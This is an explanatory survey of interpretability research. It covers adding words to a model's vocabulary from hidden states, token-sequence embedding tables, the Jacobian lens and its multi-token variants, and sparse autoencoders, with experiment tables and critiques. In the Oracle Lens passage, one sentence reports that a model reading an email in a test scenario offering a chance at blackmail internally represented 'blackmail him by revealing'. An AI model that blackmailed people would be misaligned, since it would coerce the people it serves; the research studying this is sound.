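### Adding words to the vocabulary

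Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of a multi-token word and turned it into a new row of E and a new vector in U, so that Llama2-7B could read and write the word as one token. They kept the model's own weights frozen.

They start with the earliest layer at which Patchscopes recovers the word, and leave out words that it never recovers. A hidden state from that layer can't go straight into E, because the layer and the table use different coordinates. To find a translation, the researchers run each existing token through the model by itself and look for the matrix T that brings the hidden states h(t) closest to the tokens' rows e_t:

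minimise Σ ‖T h(t) − e_t‖², subject to TᵀT = I

The condition means T can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. They fit a second matrix for U in the same way, apply each matrix to the new word's hidden state, and rescale the results to the usual length of a row.

Next comes a small correction. If ê is the translated vector, the final row is

e = ê + W ê

where W is a matrix that starts at zero. There is one such matrix for E and one for U, each shared by all the new words, and a short training run adjusts only these two. The paper calls the method "finetuning-free", which is true of the original weights, but the two matrices together contain about 34 million trainable numbers.

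For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with the average of the word's token vectors in place of the hidden state. They measured how often each model's top prediction was correct. For a new word, they accepted either the new token or the first of the old ones. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Test text | Tokens counted | Original model | Averaged vectors | Hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
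| English Wikipedia | New words | 32.2 | 17.8 | 28.4 |
| English Wikipedia | All | 52.2 | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| Biomedical abstracts | New words | 28.0 | 17.1 | 25.9 |
| Biomedical abstracts | All | 51.7 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | New words | 41.3 | 11.9 | 41.4 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | All | 53.5 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The hidden states do much better than the averages and lower overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The model also predicts the new tokens itself, choosing the whole-word token correctly 17.1% of the time for English Wikipedia, 18.0% for the abstracts and 40.2% for Arabic. Predicting a whole word at once is harder than predicting its first piece, so some loss compared with the original model is expected.

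The Arabic result is the most striking but the hardest to interpret. Only about 700 of 4,400 Arabic words passed the Patchscopes test. A matrix of width 4,096 can learn a separate correction for each of 700 vectors if none is a linear combination of the others. But if Llama2-7B splits most Arabic words into single letters, the averaged vectors are all mixtures of a few dozen embedding rows, and the matrix can't correct them one by one. The gap between the two methods may therefore reflect how easy the vectors were to correct as well as what they contained.

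The enlarged vocabulary reduced the number of tokens needed to encode the texts by 10.5% for English Wikipedia (10,100 new words), 13.5% for the abstracts (5,400 new words) and 14.5% for Arabic. The researchers chose the new words from the test texts, so the reduction on other texts would probably be smaller.

This is better evidence than Patchscopes alone, because the model has to use the vectors to predict what comes next in ordinary text. But the researchers didn't try the procedure on nonwords or on common pairs such as "of the", so the model may simply be able to compress any neighbouring tokens into one vector.

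### Models with a table for token sequences

Developers can build a list into the model instead of searching for a hidden one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs and 33 trillion sequences of three, far too many for a table to give each its own row. The table can either make sequences share rows or leave most of them out.

In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance let different token pairs share rows in a table. Their method treats token numbers as digits, so with V tokens in the vocabulary, token x after token y gets the number x + V·y. The row to look up is the remainder when this number is divided by m, the number of rows in the table. If V is 10 and m is 7, token 3 after token 4 has the number 43 and uses row 1, and token 8 after token 0 has the number 8 and also uses row 1.

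The model adds the pair's row, and a similar one for the last three tokens, to the current token's ordinary row. This limits the harm from pairs sharing a row, because the ordinary row shows whether the current token is 3 or 8. But if m is a multiple of V, all pairs that share a row end in the same token, so the ordinary row can't distinguish them. When the researchers tried this with a table of about 3.2 million rows, the improvement in training loss shrank from 0.036 to 0.012.

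A 400-million-parameter model with a table of 12.8 million rows reached the same training loss as an ordinary one-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. The lookup adds little computation, but the table adds many parameters, so the two models don't match in total size. In one test the table had 13 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 1.3 billion. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 51.0% to 52.4%.

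Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, keep an explicit list instead. Their system, SCONE, built at Google, stores up to a billion of the most frequent sequences of two to five tokens. At each position, the model finds the longest listed sequence that ends there and uses its vector in place of the token's ordinary embedding. Most entries are too rare to train individually, so a second transformer computes their vectors from the tokens during training, and the system stores the results for later use.

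| Model | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 16.08 |
| 1 billion parameters, with a billion sequences | 14.58 |
| 1.9 billion parameters | 14.60 |

The model with the table needs about half as much computation to run as the larger one. But its training included a second network with 1.8 billion parameters, so the two models did not take the same amount of computation to train. Anyone can read SCONE's list, but it isn't a lexicon, because SCONE selects entries by frequency alone and is therefore far more likely to include "of the" than "Neil Young".

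The best-matched comparison comes from Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Their module, Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, looks up the last two and the last three tokens in shared-row tables. It uses eight different row assignments for each length, so two sequences rarely collide in all of them. The lookup feeds into layers 2 and 15, where the hidden state h already reflects some of the context. A gate then compares h with a vector k, which the model computes from the retrieved rows:

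α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here d is the model's width, and σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. The model first rescales h and k to a standard length. It multiplies the retrieved content by α before adding it, so content that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks (the "experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. One had 72 experts per layer, while the other had 55 and used the freed parameters for an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters.

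| Test | Without table | With table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA (facts about named entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Performance on PopQA hardly changed, although it should have improved the most if the table mainly stored facts about names. Cheng and colleagues think the table instead frees the early layers from recognising familiar sequences, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Outside DeepSeek, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports experiments with the same combination of shared rows and a gate.

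### Do the early layers then do less?

Several results fit this explanation. Using the logit lens, Cheng and colleagues found that early layers are closer to the final prediction in the Engram model than in the model without a table. They also measured whether named entities with similar hidden states in one model have similar hidden states in the other, using the state at each name's last token. By this measure, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without a table. In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single table helped most at layer 2 and became less useful at later layers, as you would expect if the table replaces work that early layers normally do.

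These results don't measure word assembly directly. Pairs and triples of tokens are good predictors of the next token, so the retrieved vector for "Princess of" may simply make "Wales" more likely. That would bring the early layers closer to the final prediction even if they assembled words as before. The resemblance between layers 5 and 12 is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't show which processing steps the model has skipped.

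A better test would stop the pieces of a word from attending to one another in the first few layers, as Yang and colleagues did with single letters. If the table now combines the pieces instead, the Engram model should lose less accuracy than its counterpart. Nobody seems to have tried this. The early layers probably do less joining of two- and three-token sequences, but longer names still have to be put together somewhere.

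### What should count as an entry?

The length of any list depends on the standard for including a word. The loosest standard is that a researcher can decode the word from a hidden state. About 72% of the multi-token words that Kaplan and colleagues tried from English Wikipedia meet this standard, but nonwords might meet it too.

A stricter standard is causal use, meaning that removing the representation changes what the model does. A claim that the model relies on an entry should meet this standard, but the experiment that comes closest, the one with capital cities, used only single-token names.

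The third option is to require that the vector can replace the word as input. This test works for names and rare words because the word doesn't need its own row in the embedding matrix. It shows that one vector can stand in for the word, but not that the model had stored it.

Together, causal use and reuse as input would make a good standard if researchers added nonwords as a control. No published list meets it. The closest is the set of 10,100 words that Kaplan and colleagues added from English Wikipedia. Patchscopes recovered each of these words, and they work as input as a group, but nobody has tested them individually or against nonwords.

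## Can vocabulary tokens label what the middle layers represent?

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If researchers knew which direction represents "spider" in the middle layers, they could look for it to detect this step. They could use the tokenizer's vocabulary as a ready-made list of concepts and look for one new direction per token in each layer.

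Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed such directions for several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, describes a hidden state by the tokens that it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. (The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, which the method doesn't depend on.)

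### How the J-lens works

Suppose we add a tiny amount to one entry of the hidden state at a middle layer. The remaining layers turn this into small changes in the final hidden state, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with a row for each entry of the final state and a column for each entry of the middle one. It differs from text to text, because what the later layers do with a change depends on the context. The researchers therefore average it over pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

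J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t), over all prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying by U then gives one direction per token. If u_y is the vector for token y in U, its J-lens direction is

v_y = u_y J

and the token's score is the dot product v_y · h, apart from the model's usual rescaling of the final state.

A two-dimensional example shows why this helps. Say the middle layers record "spider" in the first entry of the hidden state, but U reads it from the second, so u_spider = (0, 1). In half of all texts a later layer adds the first entry to the second, and in the other half it does nothing. The Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the first case and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the second, so the average has rows (1, 0) and (½, 1). The J-lens direction for "spider" is therefore (½, 1). A hidden state of (1, 0) scores ½ under the J-lens and 0 under the logit lens, which multiplies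 the state by U directly.

In practice, Gurnee and colleagues measure the effect on the second-to-last layer of Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes adds noise. The J-lens also needs much less text than they use. With only ten prompts, it did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests why directions defined by their effect on the output might also reveal intermediate steps. His explanation appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of outside researchers' responses to the paper, which Anthropic invited and published. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the token "Jordan", before later text determines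 which of them are relevant. Many later computations may use "basketball", so storing it in the same direction every time is efficient. In some texts, one of those computations leads the model to write "basketball", and averaging over many texts links the stored direction to the token.

### Comparison with the logit lens and tuned lens

For a question whose answer is "red", the J-lens shows "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.) The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 on and mostly misses "Mars".

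The tuned lens misses the intermediate step because its correction for each layer is trained to match the model's final output. If a state containing "Mars" usually leads to "red", the lens learns to predict "red". The Jacobian measures only the response to a tiny change, which, as Nanda points out, is too small to trigger the further processing that would turn one concept into another.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, including two-step questions, rhymes and misspelled words. The J-lens ranked the intermediate highest on average in all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they count in its favour. In two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding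 direction from either of the other lenses. Nanda observes that versions of the J-lens limited to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens in these tests, so most of the measured advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens.

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens produces noise. It becomes readable at about layer 38, and from about layer 92 it mostly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether an averaged Jacobian is too crude a summary of so many layers of processing. The lens's limitations probably explain at least some of the noise, because Patchscopes could identify many words from early hidden states in Llama2-7B.

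### Swapping one part of a concept

The J-lens scores every token, but it doesn't measure how much of a hidden state the tokens account for. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some weighted sum of J-lens directions can produce practically any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions per sum, usually at most 25, and no negative weights. They define the J-space as the set of all vectors that such sums can produce.

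The three directions a, b and c from the earlier example lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If each sum may use only one direction, the J-space is three rays from the origin. The point (1, 0.2) then splits into (1, 0), on the ray for a, and a remainder of (0, 0.2). If sums may use two directions, the J-space also includes the wedges between the rays and fills the plane. In a space of several thousand dimensions, sums of 25 directions come nowhere near filling the space, so most vectors have a large remainder.

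To find out which part the model uses, the researchers built concept vectors without the J-lens. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the hidden state just before the answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector as closely as they could with a sum of 16 J-lens directions. This sum, the J-space part, held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance (its squared length), and the remainder held about 93%.

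In the first test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped the chosen item for one outside the model's ten most likely answers. They did this in three ways, exchanging the J-space parts of the two items' vectors, the remainders of those vectors, or the plain J-lens directions for the two words. They scaled all changes to the same size and counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the top five outputs.

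A second test used 90 two-step questions in which the model must identify an intermediate, such as China, without naming it. The researchers built the vector for "China" by averaging hidden states over prompts that hint at China in different ways, then subtracting the average for all the intermediates. With 25 directions, the J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance. A swap from China to France succeeded if the model's top answer became the correct one for France.

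| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 6–7% means little by itself. Sixteen directions picked from 130,000 random ones would capture about 6% of any vector in 4,096 dimensions and about 3% in 8,192, and Anthropic hasn't published the width of Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues measure whole hidden states, they subtract the share that random directions would explain and still find up to 10%, but they don't appear to have made that subtraction for the 6–7%. The success rates do show that the J-space part is special.

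Naming an item is a weak test, however, because J-lens directions are defined as the ones that make the model produce particular tokens, so we would expect them to control which word it produces. The two-step questions are more convincing because the model never writes "China" or "France" and has to use the swapped concept to find a different answer.

The last row of the table is meant to show whether the remainder has an effect of its own. Swapping the remainder might make later layers recompute "France" and write it into the J-space, and holding the J-lens coordinates fixed prevents this. But the researchers fixed them at their original values, so the J-space part still represented China while the remainder represented France. The fall from 28% to 6% therefore shows that the J-space part usually outweighs the remainder when the two conflict, but not that the remainder contributes nothing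 when they agree.

Another objection is that "France" and "Paris" may have similar directions, so swapping in "France" also partly swaps in "Paris". If so, both swaps should work at about the same depth. But in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept (such as "France") took effect earlier than swapping the answer (such as "Paris"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda finds this persuasive. He also reports replicating the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. For some of his prompts, though, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the objection may still hold for some questions in some models.

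### What the token directions leave out

Even when a concept has its own token, a model can represent it in a form that the token's direction doesn't capture. The researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Over eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language or author but hardly affected the continuation and detection tasks.

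The model must therefore represent the language in at least two ways, only one of which depends on the direction for "Spanish". The same applies to line length. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with line breaks at a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters the line had, and even more often when it was asked which letter that number starts with.

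In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when the band was widest, and the model became much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation and sonnet writing. So a dictionary of token directions covers much of what the model uses for multi-step reasoning but little of what it needs for routine reading. Sparse autoencoder features from the same model also suggest that the dictionary's coverage is limited, since at most about 15% of them line up with a few J-lens directions.

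Some concepts also don't match their tokens well. In one experiment, the researchers swapped a country, month, animal or number in prompts that asked for different facts about it. The answer changed correctly in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may not match those of the number tokens. Nanda expects models to have a direction for larger numbers like twenty-two, but many tokenizers split that number into separate digits, so no single token stands for it.

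Conversely, one idea can activate many tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". By the researchers' measure, about 25 token directions are active at a typical position. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who also commented on the paper, objected that this count probably overstates the number of separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues added further experiments while the commentary was being written, and the results support the objection. For lists of unrelated words, the readouts contained only about six of the words at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

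A token may label something other than its usual meaning. In Qwen, Nanda found that Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" became active on ambiguous sentences. Preliminary evidence suggests that they also affected how the model processed those sentences. Such a label is more like a note about the text than a concept in it. Gurnee and colleagues also report readouts that they can't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise or concepts that no single token names.

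The input doesn't have to be words. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a face drawn with punctuation marks, or the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, its J-lens readouts contained a series of recognisable intermediate concepts, while the logit lens showed mostly noise. Vision-language models also take image patches as input, and these have no row in E. Earlier researchers still labelled the hidden states at these patches with words, either by multiplying those states by U or by finding the most similar hidden states from ordinary text. This shows that picture and text representations share some directions, but not that words capture everything in a picture, because both methods can only return words. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that a model able to produce images might also develop directions for visual content with no verbal equivalent.

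### Concepts that take several tokens

The J-lens has no direction for "black hole". When a hidden state represents a black hole, the lens can at best show "black", which is also the first token of "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't help, because the sum loses the word order, as it did with "Neil Young". Researchers also can't simply compute the Jacobian for the whole phrase, because the probability of "hole" depends on the model having already produced "black".

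In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues propose two ways round this. The first, Template Lens, starts from a list of words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it without using it. A passage for "black hole" might end with "not even light can escape from a". The researchers average the hidden states at the end of these passages and compute

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_word − μ_all)

Here μ_word is the average for the word, μ_all is the average for all words, and Σ describes how much the hidden states vary in each direction and how those variations are related. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. If the hidden states followed a normal distribution, the result would be close to a J-lens direction for the whole word, because the average slope of a function of normally distributed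 data can be computed from averages like these.

The researchers built templates for about 12,700 common words. For intermediates of one to four tokens, the J-lens became much worse as the length grew, while Template Lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the templates for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, Template Lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and some words appear in its readouts whatever the text is about.

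Oracle Lens doesn't need a list. It trains one model to turn any phrase into a template-like vector, then freezes that model and trains a second, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors add up to something close to a given hidden state. For "black hole", the oracle would have to come up with the phrase itself. In Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance, but this figure is hard to compare with the J-space's because it was calculated after a rescaling. When the model read an email in a scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, one of the phrases was "blackmail him by revealing", where the J-lens could show only "black".

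Gong, Huang and Wang (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026) try to get similar results with much less preparation. (Xijie Gong of Tsinghua University is not the Gong of *Faithful-Patchscopes*.) They illustrate their method, Concept Lens, by asking Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

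Concept Lens uses tokens from the J-lens ranking, such as "black", as possible first tokens of a phrase. The model sees the original prompt again and completes each one, which produces a list of candidates. To get a vector for a candidate, Concept Lens asks the model to remember the phrase and follows it with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It records the hidden states in that sentence, where the phrase is the only thing that varies, and computes

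v = Σ α_t (h_t − μ_t)

where h_t is the hidden state at position t of the sentence, μ_t is the background that would be there with any phrase, and α_t is a weight fitted on single-token words. Next, it uses the Jacobians to translate v to the layer under study. The candidate's score depends on how closely the predicted effect of v on the final state matches that of the original hidden state. Single tokens receive scores on the same scale, and in this example "black hole" comes first overall.

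The researchers tested the second stage on 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models, which have 8 to 70 billion parameters. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and compared the vector for the pieces with the J-lens directions of all 500 words. The right word ranked first in 98.0–99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when they used the first piece alone or the average of both. This shows that the models join the pieces and still have the joined word available several tokens later. But every test word has its own row in E, as in the detokenization experiments, so the result may not carry over to names and phrases.

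For the full method, they wrote 2,400 prompts that each hint at a multi-token intermediate concept. A trial counted as a success (Rank@10) if the concept was among the top ten entries at any layer in the readable range. They also ran Concept Lens with R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda published in August 2026 to give more faithful readouts in early layers. The averages over the five models were:

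| Method | Target among the candidates | Target in the top ten | Top ten if the target is added to the candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Finding candidates is the main difficulty for all three methods. When the target was among their candidates, they ranked it in the top ten about 85% of the time. Template Lens scores low mostly because its fixed list lacks three quarters of the targets, even after Gong and colleagues enlarged it to 38,400 entries. Concept Lens misses targets mainly because it doesn't find the right first token. Given that token and the prompt, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time. R-lens probably helps because it ranks the first token higher, which suggests that a better lens can recover some of what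 the J-lens misses.

The model sees the prompt when it proposes candidates, so "black hole" could get onto the list just because the prompt describes one. The scoring stage has to establish whether the hidden state contains the concept. Gong and colleagues tested the scoring by keeping the candidates fixed and substituting the hidden state from a similar prompt about a different concept. The ranking shifted towards that concept, so the scores depend on the hidden state.

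Swapping the vectors of two concepts also changed the models' answers. In 15.7–59.4% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, the new concept's answer entered the top ten and the old one left it. Random directions of the same size did this in at most 1.6% of trials, and Template Lens directions in 1.4–9.8%. Gurnee and colleagues had found that Template Lens swaps worked about as well as J-lens swaps on single-token concepts and better on longer ones. The two groups used different models, prompts and definitions of success, and neither has tried the other's test, so it is unclear how well Template Lens directions work for interventions.

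Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing Concept Lens for Qwen3.6-27B takes 0.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor, once the underlying lens exists. Template Lens takes 20–30 hours, plus $1,500–2,000 to generate the passages, and Oracle Lens takes 2,000–4,000 hours for a single layer.

With Concept Lens, researchers can look for phrases that no tokenizer would include. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both puzzles in one pair, although one of them contradicted itself. The phrase "contradiction between the statements" ranked near the top only for the contradictory puzzle. The example is hand-picked, but it shows the kind of concept that a list of tokens can't express.

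But Concept Lens computes a vector for any phrase, whether or not the model has ever treated that phrase as a unit, and would do the same for a nonword such as "nonwith". A high score is evidence that the hidden state resembles what the model computes when it reads the phrase, but the model could compute this by combining several simpler concepts. So the method extends the labels well beyond the vocabulary, but it doesn't show which of the labelled concepts have their own entries.

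## Do learned feature dictionaries find concepts that the vocabulary lacks?

The J-lens and Concept Lens both start from words and compute a direction for each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions from hidden states without labels, and researchers then interpret each direction by finding what the texts that activate it have in common. An SAE could therefore find concepts that nobody thought to look for, including ones that no word names.

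### Rebuilding a hidden state

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each feature in a hidden state h, and the decoder rebuilds h from those strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j

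The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt state. The second is the sum of the strengths, which penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

This invented example has three dimensions and four features. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, but the encoder adds an offset of −0.5 to each feature and the decoder has no offset. The hidden state is (2.5, 1.5, 0.1).

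| Feature | Direction | Dot product minus 0.5 | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| danger | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2 |
| weather | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1 |
| cooking | (0, 0, 1) | −0.4 | 0 |
| sport | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.92 | 0 |

The decoder adds twice the first direction to the second and gets (2, 1, 0). The squared error is 0.51. If λ is 0.1, the penalty on the strengths adds 0.3, for a loss of 0.81.

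The offset removes the weak cooking feature, but it also weakens the two features that belong there. Newer designs avoid this by choosing the active features differently. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of hidden states, and JumpReLU removes only strengths below a learned threshold. With TopK, k = 2 and no offset, the rebuilt state in the example would be (2.5, 1.5, 0), with an error of only 0.01.

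In 2023, two groups, one of them Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to small language models and found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and the open Gemma models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent uses, including debugging deployed models and looking for biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

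Learned feature dictionaries are large, but some are no larger than the model's vocabulary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 131,072 features for Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000. So whether the features differ from the tokens matters more than how many there are.

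### Separating the senses of a word

The idea is older than language models of this kind. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trace it to work on static word vectors, which, like the rows of E, are the same in every context. In the best-known example, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues used it to separate the senses of a word such as "tie".

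They assume that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. Under their model of how text arises, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" were about sport and one quarter about clothing, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

As with any overcomplete dictionary, the vector alone doesn't determine the sum, so Arora and colleagues split all the word vectors at once. They looked for about 2,000 shared directions, which they call atoms, such that each word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five. Words like "trousers" and "blouse" already need a direction for clothing, so the method can reuse it for "tie". These are some of the words nearest to the five atoms for "tie" and for "spring":

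| tie | spring |
| --- | --- |
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowering, fragrant |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The opera atom for "tie" is a mistake, which the researchers say is common for the last one or two atoms. To test the assumption about weighted sums, they merged random pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two senses each. They then retrained the merged vectors and compared them with the predicted sums. For GloVe vectors, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when about 90% of the vocabulary was artificial.

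In another test, the method had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20. It chose four senses each time. Of its choices, 65% were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as non-native English speakers did. The method needed the word's own vector as well as the atoms, because English has far more word senses than the 2,000 atoms.

A hidden state has an advantage over a word vector because the context may already have selected one sense of the word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) tests whether SAE features for GPT-2 small reflect this, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. Ideally, the most active feature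 at the word should differ only when the meaning does.

In deeper layers, pairs with different meanings more often had different top features. This is weak evidence by itself, because a dictionary whose top feature changed at random from sentence to sentence would also score well. Larger dictionaries did better overall, up to a point. Plain ReLU dictionaries scored higher than JumpReLU and TopK on a combined measure that also includes pairs with the same meaning, although the newer designs reconstruct hidden states more accurately.

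### A feature without a token

A sense of "space" at least belongs to a word in the vocabulary. Some features don't correspond to any word. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, show one from layer 8 of GPT-2 small that they call a health hazard feature. The texts that activate it mention sickness, injury, toxic fumes, coastal erosion, rust, unauthorized access to data, the foreclosure of a home, and asteroid showers. They have hardly any vocabulary in common. What they share is a harm that someone might want to prevent, and GPT-2 has no token for that. ("Hazard" comes close, but even the researchers' own label doesn't fit a foreclosure.)

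Features can also respond to a whole language. Minegishi and colleagues mention a feature for Hebrew from earlier work on Anthropic's models. Although "Hebrew" is an English word, no token in Hebrew text corresponds to a feature that is active throughout that text.

Dictionaries do contain entries that the vocabulary lacks. But Dooms and Wilhelm say that they picked their examples, so the examples don't show how typical such entries are.

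### How many features restate the current token?

Dooms and Wilhelm also looked at the first 21 features of a widely used public dictionary for the same layer. They classified nine as responding to a single token, such as "told", "recipe" or "With", and four more as responding to a set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". They estimate that 35–45% of all features in the dictionary mainly rebuild common tokens and almost 70% mainly rebuild common pairs of tokens, with some overlap between the two groups.

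They see two causes. One is that the current token makes up much of the hidden state, even in deep layers. They compared hidden states from ordinary text with the states that each token produces on its own, right after the start of a text. In every model and layer they tested, the closest match was the current token, or a variant in spacing or capitals, more than 20% of the time. The other cause is the training data. Some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others, so an SAE can reduce its average error most easily by giving the common ones their own features.

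The estimates may be too high. The researchers tested features by feeding the model one token at a time, and 76% of the features in layer 8 responded to at least one token. But a feature for hazards should also respond to "injury" on its own. It differs from a feature for the token "injury" because it responds to rust and erosion as well.

Their remedy, the tokenized SAE, gives the decoder a table L with one vector for each token t:

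ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec + L(t)

The table represents the current token, so the features only have to represent what the context adds. In GPT-2 small, fewer than 5% of the features in these dictionaries respond to any token on its own. The dictionaries rebuild hidden states as well as ordinary ones do, while using about 25% fewer active features. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing the hidden states at layer 12 with their rebuilt versions raised prediction loss by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it.

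The features that remain are more varied, but few are abstract. In a small blind study, their complexity averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), compared with 1.7 for an otherwise similar dictionary without the table. Only one of the first 25 features responds to an overall theme, film plots. Most of the others detect word fragments or short patterns, such as a number followed by "feet" or "degrees". These also have no token of their own, but they are closer to common phrases than to concepts.

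### Features from untrained networks

If a dictionary describes what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should give much worse results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

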